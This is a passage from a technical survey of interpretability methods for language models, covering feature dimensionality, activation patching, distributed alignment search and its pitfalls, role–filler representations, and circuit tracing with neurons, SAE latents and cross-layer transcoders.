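The method chooses directions by their effect on the model's words, so some link with its output is inevitable. It is more informative that the other 93% of a concept's vector had so little effect. A probe that keeps the directions with the most variance could reconstruct most of a concept's vector and still miss the part that matters for this task. The method is also limited in scale, because it assigns directions only to single tokens and many concepts take several.

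### How common such features are

Most of the clear examples are ordered quantities, such as days, months, years and character counts. Among Engels and colleagues' 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, the ring for days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th, so several clusters without an obvious meaning scored higher. Combining the two scores differently moved the months to 105th. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few interpretable cases. Irreducible features may be rare, or the clustering may miss some. Others may have more than two dimensions, which the tests would not detect well, or may be among the high-scoring clusters that nobody has managed to interpret.

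Dalili and Mahdavi looked for low-dimensional structure across a whole layer of GPT-2. They divided its activation vectors into 256 clusters and fitted a 16-dimensional subspace to each. Reconstructing each vector from up to 16 of these subspaces captured 84.0% of the variance, compared with 74.5% for 256 principal components. But the principal components are fixed, while this method can use different directions for each input. A dictionary of single directions can do that too, so the comparison doesn't show that the features themselves have several dimensions.

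They also examined clusters of similar latents in published SAEs. The median cluster had 1.67 latents for each dimension it needed in Mistral 7B and 2.18 in GPT-2. Some redundancy is therefore common, but a typical cluster doesn't have dozens of latents per dimension.

There is also direct evidence for features that occupy a single direction. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found one-dimensional representations of truth, latitude, longitude and the positions of pieces in Othello, and they call the evidence for such features convincing. These results are worth checking for further dimensions, because a single direction also predicted the count almost perfectly in the line-position study, where the representation was curved. But an accurate linear readout is not evidence of a curve, and one dimension may be enough for an on–off feature such as whether a text is in French.

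Single directions can also describe a multi-dimensional feature if enough of them are active together. Engels and colleagues' hypothesis is therefore stricter than the one-dimensional version, because it adds a claim about which directions belong together. For Claude's line position, Gurnee and colleagues consider the ten latents a complete description apart from reconstruction error. The curve is a simpler description, but they could draw it only because they knew which quantity varied along it. For concepts without such an obvious scale, separate latents may be the only description researchers can currently obtain.

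## Interventions that test which units carry a variable

Researchers can test whether a network uses a unit by intervening on it, as Engels and colleagues did with the ring that represents days of the week in Mistral. To compare units of different sizes, researchers can try to make the same change through a neuron, a direction, a subspace or a whole vector, then check whether the output changes as intended and whether anything else changes.

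### Activation patching and the indirect effect

Activation patching uses two inputs, a source and a base. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the value of a unit, then runs it on the base and replaces the unit's normal value with the recorded one. The survey of mediators by Mueller and colleagues measures the result by the unit's indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

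Here x is the base input, z is the unit, z₁ is its normal value and z₂ is the replacement. The measure m describes the output, for example the score of "great" minus the score of "terrible" at the end of a film review. "Do" means that the researcher sets z directly without changing the input. Suppose m is 4 for a positive review and −4 for a negative one. If patching a unit's value from the negative review into the positive one lowers m to 1, the unit's indirect effect is 3, while the total effect of switching the whole input is 8.

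The effect depends on how many tokens the researcher patches, as well as how many neurons. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) patched Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, using pairs of film reviews that differed in an adjective and a verb. Replacing the vectors at every token of one layer gives exactly the total effect, because the later layers receive nothing else that differs between the two inputs. At layer 2, replacing only the adjective's vector or only the verb's moved the answer about half as far.

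Researchers can also replace z with zero or an average, but a value from a real input has the advantage of being one the network produces. This advantage is weaker when they patch only part of a vector, since the network may never produce the new part together with the rest of the old vector.

### Searching for a subspace

A variable spread across several neurons calls for a different unit. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one. It works as follows:

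1. The researcher proposes an algorithm for the network's task, then chooses one of its variables and a vector in the network that might carry it.
2. A rotation re-expresses the vector along new perpendicular axes.
3. The researcher rotates the vectors from a base and a source input, copies k coordinates from the source to the base, and rotates the result back.
4. The rest of the network runs on this vector. The researcher compares its output with what the algorithm would give if the chosen variable had its source value and everything else stayed the same.
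5. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to bring the two outputs closer, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

If the columns of a matrix P are the k chosen directions, the patched vector is h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base). The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" only if both are 1. Its two neurons are a rotated copy of the inputs:

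- neuron 1 = 0.94p − 0.34q
- neuron 2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

The output is "true" if the two neurons' activations sum to more than 1.8. Suppose the base input has p = 0 and q = 1, and the source input has p = 1 and q = 1. Copying p from the source should make the output true. But patching neuron 1 gives a sum of 1.54 and patching neuron 2 gives 0.94, so the output stays false. Rotating the vector of activations by 20 degrees recovers p and q as separate coordinates. Replacing the base's p coordinate with the source's and rotating back gives a sum of 1.88, so the output becomes true. A researcher who patched only individual neurons would have concluded that the network doesn't store p separately.

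### Choosing k

As an example of a variable that needs two dimensions, suppose a layer uses its first two coordinates to place the four seasons at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Its third coordinate is 1 for English and −1 for French. Later layers pick the season whose point best matches the first two coordinates and name it in the language given by the third.

With k = 2, DAS can swap the whole plane of the seasons, which changes the season correctly for all 12 ordered pairs of different seasons. With k = 1, it can copy only one weighted sum of the coordinates, leaving the rest of the base's position unchanged. Swapping along (1/√2, −1/√2) turns spring into summer whether the source is summer or autumn. Even the best single direction gets only 6 of the 12 pairs right, but a researcher who tested only spring and summer would still see a perfect score.

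With k = 3, the swap copies the language too, so an English prompt gets a French answer. The test misses this error if the two inputs in every pair are in the same language. Testing enough values of the variable reveals a k that is too small, but detecting one that is too large requires pairs whose base and source also differ in other properties.

In ordinary DAS, the researcher has to search for k by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents Boundless DAS, which learns a mask value between 0 and 1 for each rotated coordinate. This value determines how much of the coordinate comes from the source, so training finds k along with the rotation. When an algorithm has several variables, each has its own group of coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a further group for activity that does not affect the behaviour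 under study.

A perfect IIA score doesn't guarantee that the subspace holds only the proposed variable. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether (w = x) = (y = z) for four input symbols, and fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. DAS reached 100% IIA on both tasks. In the small network, the subspace for "w = x" did not break down into representations of w and x, so the network had stored the comparison itself. In the language model, the subspace for "this word implies that word" did break down into the identities of the two words. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the intervention succeeded even though the subspace held more than the relation.

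### Comparing units on a benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a benchmark that includes a comparison of units of different kinds. Most of its tests patch the residual stream in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5-0.5B, on four tasks:

- In multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, the variables are the position of the correct answer and the letter that the model should output.
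- ARC (Easy), a set of school science questions, has the same format and variables.
- In two-digit addition, the variable is whether the units digits produce a carry. For 17 + 25, removing the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32.
- RAVEL, a dataset about cities, has separate variables for a city's country, continent and language.

The benchmark compares DAS with neurons (here, coordinates of the residual stream), principal components, SAE latents and the whole vector. For neurons, principal components and latents, the researchers trained a mask that selects which units to swap. The table gives the IIA for Llama 3.1 8B in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

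| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions: position | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Colour questions: letter | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| ARC: position | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| ARC: letter | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
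| Addition: carry | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| RAVEL: continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| RAVEL: country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| RAVEL: language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

Across all three models, DAS had a higher average than neurons for every variable except the carry in Gemma, where every method was at chance. SAE latents had a lower average than neurons in all 16 comparisons, though a few gaps were only one or two points. In their best layers, the latents sometimes scored slightly higher than neurons.

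DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions from examples of how the output should change, while SAEs and principal components are unsupervised. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat DAS as an upper reference point for unsupervised methods. The comparison between latents and neurons is fairer, since the same kind of supervised mask selected from each. Its result is also surprising, since the residual stream's axes are arbitrary. But a mask can select many neurons together, so the result doesn't show that single neurons carry these variables.

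The scores for the whole vector show what goes wrong when a unit is too large. In some layers, swapping the whole vector transfers the answer's letter perfectly, because by that point the letter determines the output. The swap does worse on position, since a vector that also contains the letter copies both. RAVEL makes this error easy to detect because half of its prompts ask about the attribute that the swap should change, and half ask about an attribute that should stay the same. A method that copied every attribute together would be right on the first half and wrong on the second, for a score of about 50%, which is close to the whole vector's averages of 47–53%.

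An attention head can also be too large a unit to isolate one variable. GPT-2 can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", and earlier work had identified four heads that make it less likely to repeat "John". These heads carry information about both the repeated name and its position. The researchers tried every assignment of whole heads to these two variables and measured how far the patched model's preference between the names was from the algorithm's. The mean squared error was 2.82 for the name and 2.45 for the position, compared with 2.08 and 2.20 when DAS used parts of the heads' outputs.

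No unit isolated the carry variable well. There were faint signs of success in Llama, which treats a two-digit number as one token, whereas Gemma splits it into digits. The models may not compute a carry at all, or they may store it in a form that no subspace can isolate.

### Non-linear methods and maps that match anything

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition based on the benchmark. One team entered the track for causal variables, with two extensions of DAS. The first added a small neural network to the training procedure, and the second added only a tanh function, which squeezes each value to between −1 and 1.

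On RAVEL with Llama, the tanh version raised the average IIA from 75% to 84% for continents, from 58% to 70% for countries and from 63% to 72% for languages. The neural network version scored within a point of the tanh version on all three. On the colour questions, the neural network version scored one point higher than DAS for the letter and four points higher for the position. The tanh version did not improve the score for the carry.

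Arad and colleagues used the small neural network only during training, so the gain may come from finding better directions rather than from a non-linear feature. They also warn that a non-linear method can find variables that the network doesn't have. They cite *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), in which Sutter and colleagues argue that unrestricted non-linear maps can match almost any network to almost any algorithm.

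The task with four symbols shows how this can happen. Suppose each symbol is 0 or 1, and consider the input layer, where the network has not yet compared anything. A non-linear map can turn the pair (w, x) into (e, w), where e is 1 if the symbols match and 0 if they don't. The map is invertible, because x is w when e is 1 and 1 − w when e is 0. If a researcher copies e from a source and inverts the map, the result is a valid pair of symbols that match or differ as the source's did. A network that solves the task will then give the expected output every time, so the IIA is 100% even though the map computed the comparison.

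A rotation has less freedom than the non-linear map because it can swap only weighted sums of w and x. None of these sums equals e, so any success depends on what the network does with them. A flexible classifier probe has the same weakness as the non-linear map, but the weakness is harder to notice in an intervention because the network's answer changes.

Restricting the map to rotations doesn't remove the problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that Sutter and colleagues also saw linear maps reach an IIA above the network's accuracy, which suggests the maps had partly learned the task. Even a single direction in Gemma 2's 2,304 dimensions has 2,303 free parameters, while the colour questions provide only 110 training examples. DAS scored well on new questions, so it hadn't merely memorised the training set, but the new questions followed the same template.

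### Pathways that the network does not normally use

A linear patch can also produce the right output through a part of the network that is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues describe this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), using a network with three hidden neurons. In a version with simple numbers, an input x sets neurons 1 and 3 to x and leaves neuron 2 at 0, and the output is twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3. Neuron 1 doesn't affect the output and neuron 2 is always 0, so only neuron 3 carries x to the output.

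With x = 1 in the base and x = 3 in the source, the base vector is (1, 0, 1) and the source vector is (3, 0, 3). Patching neuron 3 changes the output from 1 to 3, as it should, while patching neuron 1 or neuron 2 alone changes nothing. But patching the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which contains no part of neuron 3, has exactly the same effect as patching neuron 3. It gives the vector (2, 1, 1), and the output is again 3. The direction varies with x because of neuron 1 and affects the output because of neuron 2.

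DAS optimizes for any direction that produces the right output, so it can select one like this. The paper suggests splitting the direction into a part that affects the output and a part that doesn't, then patching only the first part. In the example, the first part is neuron 2, and patching it has no effect because it is 0 for both inputs. An effect of about the same size as before would have been evidence against the illusion. A researcher can also measure how much activations on ordinary inputs vary along each part, since they hardly vary along a dormant one.

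Makelov and colleagues explained a language model result this way, but Wu and colleagues disputed their interpretation in a 2024 reply. The diagnosis is clear in the toy network because its weights are known and neuron 2 is always 0. In a language model, a direction that hardly varies on the test inputs may vary on others, so whether a pathway counts as dormant depends partly on which inputs the researcher tests.

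### Effects larger than the whole vector's

A patch can have an effect that the network doesn't normally produce because it activates a dormant pathway, or because the patched direction leaves out activity that works against the change. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that when the change is small, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of the vector add up to the effect of patching the whole vector. If Δ is the difference between the source and base vectors and w is the gradient of the output measure, patching the whole vector changes the output by about w·Δ, and patching a direction d changes it by about (w·d)(d·Δ).

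With w = (3, 1) and Δ = (1, −1), patching the whole vector has an effect of 3 − 1 = 2. Patching neuron 1 alone has an effect of 3, because it leaves out neuron 2's contribution of −1. For a single pair, the largest effect of patching any one direction is (w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)/2, which is 3.24 here. This maximum can exceed the whole vector's effect by a much larger factor when w and Δ are close to perpendicular. At an angle of 80 degrees, it is 3.4 times the whole vector's effect.

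So a larger effect isn't evidence of a better match between the unit and the variable. In published results, DAS often has a larger effect than patching the whole vector. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, the median DAS score was two to three times the score for patching the whole vector. For the film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching the last vector before the output with DAS had three times the total effect.

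They traced most of the excess to the training objective. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a stronger preference for the intended answer. When they changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect of switching the whole input, the result was close to that effect in 14 models. Inside the networks, ordinary DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole vector at most of the locations they tested, including some where patching the whole vector had no significant effect. A researcher who relied on DAS alone could conclude that a layer carries a variable when the network transmits nothing measurable from that layer.

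Some of DAS's lead on the benchmark may have the same cause. However, IIA counts only whether the answer is right, so a stronger effect doesn't help once the answer has changed. A stronger effect also doesn't help on the RAVEL prompts where the answer should stay the same, so DAS must be isolating the attributes to some extent.

Because of these problems, researchers should limit how freely a method can search. Patching the whole vector requires no training, so its effect is a reference for how much effect a part can plausibly have. The family of maps should be simple and fixed in advance, and researchers can test it where the variable can't exist, such as in the input layer or in a network with random weights. If the method succeeds there, its success elsewhere is only weak evidence that the units carry the variable. These checks serve the same purpose as the control tasks for classifier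 probes.

### Units made of roles and fillers

DAS trains on the effect it is supposed to demonstrate. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, avoid this by fitting a formula to the activation vectors and using interventions only afterwards. Their units also address word order, which simple directions don't capture. If a network represented a sentence as the sum of one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation.

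The formula combines each word, called a filler, with its position, called a role. If the filler vector is f and the role vector is r, their tensor product f ⊗ r is a grid containing every number in f multiplied by every number in r. For example, let "cats" be (1, 2), "dogs" be (3, 1), the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role be (0, 1). Ignoring the verb, "cats chase dogs" puts (1, 2) in the first column of the grid and (3, 1) in the second. "Dogs chase cats" reverses the columns, whereas adding the word vectors gives (4, 3) for both sentences. A learned matrix W and offset b then turn the sum of these grids into an activation vector:

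E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

The researcher chooses the roles, and training finds the vectors, W and b that best reproduce the network's activations. In small networks trained to copy, reverse or interleave letters, a scheme with 21 roles based on distance from both ends of the list worked well. A scheme with 729 roles, based on each letter's neighbours, did worse despite having more parameters, so the formula's success doesn't come simply from its flexibility.

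McCoy and colleagues then studied GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language. They replaced the vectors for the variable part of the input, at every layer and token, with vectors from the formula. When they used roles designed for each task, such as "adjective modifying the object", average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

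This replacement shows that the formula retains the information the model needs, but the formula may also add information, because it is given the correct words and roles. In a separate test, decoders trained to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's vector at the final full stop were right 71% of the time with the model's own middle-layer vectors and 96% of the time with the formula's. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model approximates a symbolic structure and the formula makes it exact, but the formula could also be restoring details that the model had lost.

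Editing the model's own vectors is a stronger test. To change a filler or move it to another role, the researchers subtracted the formula's vector for one role–filler pair and added the vector for another. Replacing 3 with 8 in "−2 + 3 × −4" should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. In another test, they moved an adjective from the object to the subject, and in 98% of cases GPT-OSS responded as if the original sentence had been written that way. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

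These edits could also work if the model stored "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as unrelated units. To test this, McCoy and colleagues left some role–filler pairs out of the formula's training and measured how well it approximated inputs that contained them. If the pairs were unrelated units, the formula could do no better with n unfamiliar pairs than place the leftover fillers at random, which succeeds with probability 1/n!. For every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic, it did substantially better than this when several pairs were unfamiliar. The model must therefore combine roles and fillers systematically, at least on these tasks.

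A DAS subspace and a role–filler product can describe the same structure. For a fixed role, such as subject, the formula maps filler vectors linearly to activations. The representations of all possible subjects therefore lie in one subspace, up to a fixed offset, and DAS could in principle learn to swap it. But searching for each role's subspace separately would not reveal that all the roles share the same filler vectors. The formula captures this, although the researcher has to know the roles, and the fixed templates in these tasks made them easy to define.

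Roles and fillers also differed in how many tokens had to be edited. Most edits changed the vectors of many tokens, because the formula assumes that each token's vector also represents the tokens before it. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the tokens they wanted to change, replacing a filler worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less often. GPT-OSS therefore represents a word's identity mostly at the word's own token, while it spreads information about the word's place in the structure over the tokens that follow.

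## Circuits traced with coarse, fine and cross-layer units

The interventions described so far test whether one part of a network carries one variable. To explain how a network gets from an input to an answer, researchers have to follow the computation through many parts. The result is called a circuit, a subset of units and connections that they claim carries out the task. A circuit's size depends on what counts as a unit, so comparing circuits built from attention heads, neurons and SAE latents is another way to judge which units fit the network.

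### How researchers find and score a circuit

After "The parents", a language model should prefer "are" to "is". Researchers can measure this preference as m, the score of the correct verb minus the score of the incorrect one, averaged over many sentences. To test a circuit, they leave it running and ablate everything outside it. In mean ablation, they fix each ablated unit at its average value over a reference set of inputs. If M is the full model, C is the circuit and ∅ is the model with every unit ablated, then

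faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Completeness uses the same formula for the rest of the model, with the circuit itself ablated:

completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 4.5 for the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated, 3.7 for the circuit and 0.9 for the rest of the model. The circuit's faithfulness is then 3.2/4, or 0.8, and its completeness is 0.4/4, or 0.1.

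Faithfulness and completeness detect different errors. If a network has two copies of a mechanism and either is enough, a circuit containing only one copy has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But the rest of the model still works without that copy, so the circuit's completeness is also 1, the worst possible score.

The reference set affects how large a circuit has to be, because mean ablation preserves whatever stays the same across that set. If every reference sentence needs a verb next, the units that indicate this keep their usual values even when they are outside the circuit. Averaging over ordinary text would remove that information, and the circuit would need more units to restore it.

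Researchers can't test every subset of a model's units, so they estimate each unit's indirect effect and keep the units with the largest estimates. The estimate that takes the least computation multiplies the change in a unit's value between two inputs by the gradient of m, which measures how sensitive the output is to that unit. Integrated gradients takes more computation because it averages the gradient at several points between the two values, to account for changes in sensitivity along the way. Since the estimates can be wrong, the resulting circuit may be larger than necessary.

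### Circuits of attention heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied the earlier example in which GPT-2 Small has to name Mary, not John, as the person who receives something. They found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others bring this information to the end of the sentence, where it directs a third group of heads away from "John", so that they copy the remaining name to the output.

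The circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. But when Wang and colleagues ablated all the main name-copying heads in the model, the preference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, then removed the same sets of heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The results were similar for random sets of heads and for whole groups with one function. But a search for the worst case found sets for which the difference was as large as 87% of the model's original preference, so the circuit, though faithful, was incomplete.

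The count of 26 also depends on how much each head contains, since a circuit can have fewer units when each one is larger. Four of the heads are the ones from the benchmark that mix two variables. The researchers left the MLPs out of the circuit but kept them running, although the model could not do the task when they ablated all the MLPs after the first layer.

### SAE latents appear to beat neurons

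In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used finer units. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, and looked for circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects. They used four types of sentence, including some with another noun between the subject and its verb, such as sentences beginning "The athlete that the managers like".

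On average, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons explained only half. Ablating a few latents also removed the model's ability, while hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect. The results suggested that SAE latents were much closer than neurons to the scale of the model's features.

Counting nodes gave the SAEs an unfair advantage, however. Their reconstructions missed 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and Marks and colleagues treated each missing part as an error node, which counts as one unit but contains a whole uninterpreted vector. They acknowledged that error nodes can't be compared fairly with neurons, and repeated the test without the error nodes. Removing them from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing them from the attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

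Raising the threshold for including a node made the circuit small enough to label by hand. For sentences with a relative clause, such as the one about the athlete, this left 86 nodes with a faithfulness of 0.21. One pathway detects whether the subject is singular or plural and promotes matching verbs, while another carries that information to the end of the clause. This explanation is plausible but covers about a fifth of the behaviour.

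### Reading neurons before the down-projection

The "neurons" in that comparison were coordinates of vectors with arbitrary axes, not the neurons inside an MLP, where the activation function acts. A matrix called the down-projection turns these inner neurons' activations into the MLP's output. Arora and colleagues tested whether reading neurons before the down-projection would work better than reading them after it.

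The choice can matter even when the network has only one relevant neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP has 14,336 internal neurons and an output vector of 4,096 coordinates. Suppose one internal neuron controls the verb, and the down-projection spreads its effect evenly over the output coordinates. A circuit made of internal neurons needs only that neuron to keep the whole effect, while a circuit made of output coordinates needs 3,277 of them to keep 80% of it, even though the feature is one-dimensional in both places.

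Arora and colleagues used the same four agreement tasks as the Pythia study. For each task, they selected units using 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, then tested the circuit on 40 other pairs. They compared neurons with latents from public SAEs that had eight times as many latents as their input vectors had coordinates. They counted a unit separately at each token.

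Reading the neurons before the down-projection made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The researchers found a similar reduction in two Gemma 2 models, where widening the SAEs made little difference to circuit size. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons in Llama were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents.

RelP, a better method for estimating each unit's effect, closed the remaining gap. It runs the model normally on an input, then treats the non-linear steps as multiplications by constants, for example by holding the attention weights at their values for that input. This approximation lets one backward pass estimate the effect of every neuron, whereas integrated gradients took ten passes.

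RelP also needs a correction where an MLP multiplies two signals. If the signals are 2 and 3, their product is 6. The gradient with respect to the first signal is 3, so the simple estimate of its effect is 2 × 3 = 6. The estimate for the second signal is also 6, so the two estimates add up to 12. Halving both makes them add up to the actual product.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues used RelP only to choose the neurons, and tested the circuits in the original model. The neuron circuits matched the SAE circuits, even though the SAE circuits again had the advantage that they could include error nodes. Neuron circuits also needed fewer units than the alternatives when the researchers selected units using single sentences rather than contrasting pairs.

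So the earlier evidence that neurons were too fine a unit was partly a result of where researchers read the neurons and how they estimated the neurons' effects. Changing these two choices didn't alter the network or make the units larger. The new experiments used different models from the Pythia study, so they can't show how much of its gap came from these choices. But they show that a large circuit is weak evidence of a mismatch in scale until researchers have tried reading the same kind of unit at other places.

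### A small circuit may still be hard to understand

In agreement tasks, the model chooses between two forms of a verb in a familiar sentence pattern. A neuron that responds to five unrelated things counts as one unit in a circuit traced on such a task, and if the task involves only one of those things, the other four don't affect the score. A small circuit therefore shows that a few neurons account for most of the effect on these inputs, but not that each neuron responds to only one thing.

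Arora and colleagues examined a 500-node circuit for phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". Several important neurons at the subject and the preposition tracked whether nouns were plural, and later-layer neurons at the last noun tracked the form of the next verb. But one of these neurons took negative values on plural subjects in English and positive values on what seemed to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Splitting its activation by sign would separate the two uses, though the positive activations were less consistent.

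The number of connections between neurons is another difficulty. When the researchers started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and selected connections instead of nodes, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. The circuit is sparse in neurons but has too many connections for a person to inspect one by one.

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark also found no general advantage for SAE latents over neurons, but latents may still be useful because people can label them more easily. In the Pythia study, crowdworkers rated latents as significantly more interpretable than neurons, though these neurons were again the coordinates with arbitrary axes. Marks and colleagues used such labels to edit a classifier of people's professions, in whose training data gender perfectly predicted profession. A person inspected the classifier's circuit and removed the latents that seemed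 to concern gender, which they could not have identified from the number of units in the circuit. The classifier's accuracy at predicting profession on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%.

### Units that span several layers

Heads, neurons and standard SAE latents each belong to one layer, but a feature may persist through several. For example, if five successive MLPs all strengthen the model's representation of Texas, a method that analyzes each layer separately could report five units, though they are better described as one.

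In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem with cross-layer transcoders. Each latent reads the input to one MLP, as in an ordinary transcoder, but can contribute to the predicted outputs of that MLP and every later one. One latent could therefore represent Texas in all five layers. The researchers replaced the model's MLPs with the transcoder and traced circuits in this "replacement model" instead of the original.

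The method produces an attribution graph for each prompt. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the possible output tokens and the transcoder's errors, and its connections estimate the direct effects between nodes. An error node contains the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder did not predict. Including it keeps the graph's totals correct but does not explain how the network computed that part. *circuit-tracer*, a software package for this method, also lets researchers set latents to chosen values and observe the effect on the model's output.

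The graphs don't fully explain why an attention head attends to one token rather than another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added this information by expressing attention patterns as interactions between features. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) calls this progress but notes that the resulting attention circuits are usually still complicated, because features are in superposition across heads. So a single head can be too coarse a unit for one feature and too small for another.

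Cross-layer units can also hide steps in the network's computation. Suppose a network uses "Dallas" to retrieve "Texas" in one layer, then uses "Texas" to retrieve "Austin" in the next. Separate transcoders would need a latent for each step. A single cross-layer latent could respond to "Dallas" and write "Texas" in the first layer and "Austin" in the second. It would predict both outputs correctly with one active latent instead of two, so a sparsity penalty could favour it. But the graph would show "Dallas" leading directly to "Austin", which wrongly implies that replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the network would leave the answer unchanged.

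The LessWrong post *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* shows this kind of rewriting in a small logical network whose true circuit is known. It also reports preliminary evidence from language models, where per-layer transcoders sometimes implied a very different circuit from cross-layer ones. A cross-layer unit is therefore appropriate when several layers repeat or strengthen one feature, but too coarse when they perform successive steps.

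### Grouping units into larger nodes

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders to trace how a Claude model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps among the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Using neurons avoids the risk that a cross-layer latent has merged the two steps.

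The researchers' automatic method selected 257 neurons. From these, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They had also excluded 12 neurons that were active on every task and seemed to provide no information specific to this one. Choosing neurons by their descriptions could by itself have produced the expected categories, so they tested each group's role by changing its activity. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capital of another state.

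In a separate test, changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions of this type. Individual neurons can therefore have large, intelligible effects, even though the automatic circuit was too large to interpret without selection.

Researchers who use attribution graphs commonly group nodes that share a role into "supernodes" by hand, so a readable graph may contain a few large units that the tracing method did not find. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to automate this step in *ADAG*. For each neuron, their method records how much each input token contributes to its activation and how much the neuron contributes to each possible output, then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. Two neurons that respond to the same words but have opposite effects on the answer get a similarity of zero.

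On the questions about capitals, the method separated opposing neurons almost completely, but its groups were not sharply distinct. Their silhouette score, which is 1 for well-separated groups and about 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. The researchers also had to choose the number of groups. The supernodes may help people understand the circuit, but with scores this low there is little reason to think their boundaries reflect divisions in the network itself.

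### Features spread over several tokens

The number of tokens a feature occupies has received less attention than the number of neurons or layers. In the ADAG study, Arora and colleagues randomly chose 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and measured which words produced their strongest activations. The eight preceding tokens were enough to explain the activations only in the first three layers. In later layers, the activations depended more on tokens further back.

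Neurons also affect predictions at later tokens. For each next-token prediction, the researchers found the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the correct answer. In the first layer, that neuron was at an earlier token more than half the time. A researcher who examines only the word on which a neuron fires may therefore miss both the cause of its activity and its main effect.

This evidence concerns how far information travels to and from neurons. It doesn't show that a feature occupies all the tokens in between, since attention can move information directly between tokens. In the agreement circuits, information about number is present at the subject, then at the following preposition, and finally at the word before the verb, which suggests that a variable can also appear in several places in turn. McCoy and colleagues' edits are more direct evidence of spread, because changing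 a word's role usually required changes at many tokens.

Gao and colleagues found a feature that depends on the whole context in a small model trained on Python code. The task is to determine whether to close one or two levels of a nested list. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and stores the result at a single token. Another head uses a high average as a sign of nesting. This implies that a longer list will dilute the signal and cause errors. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the full model and found the same weakness in ordinary models of similar ability.

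Studies also differ in whether they treat a neuron separately at each token. Arora and colleagues count one neuron at two tokens as two nodes, while Gao and colleagues keep or remove a neuron at all tokens together. Comparing their circuit sizes directly would therefore be misleading even if both had studied the same model.

### Groups of neurons

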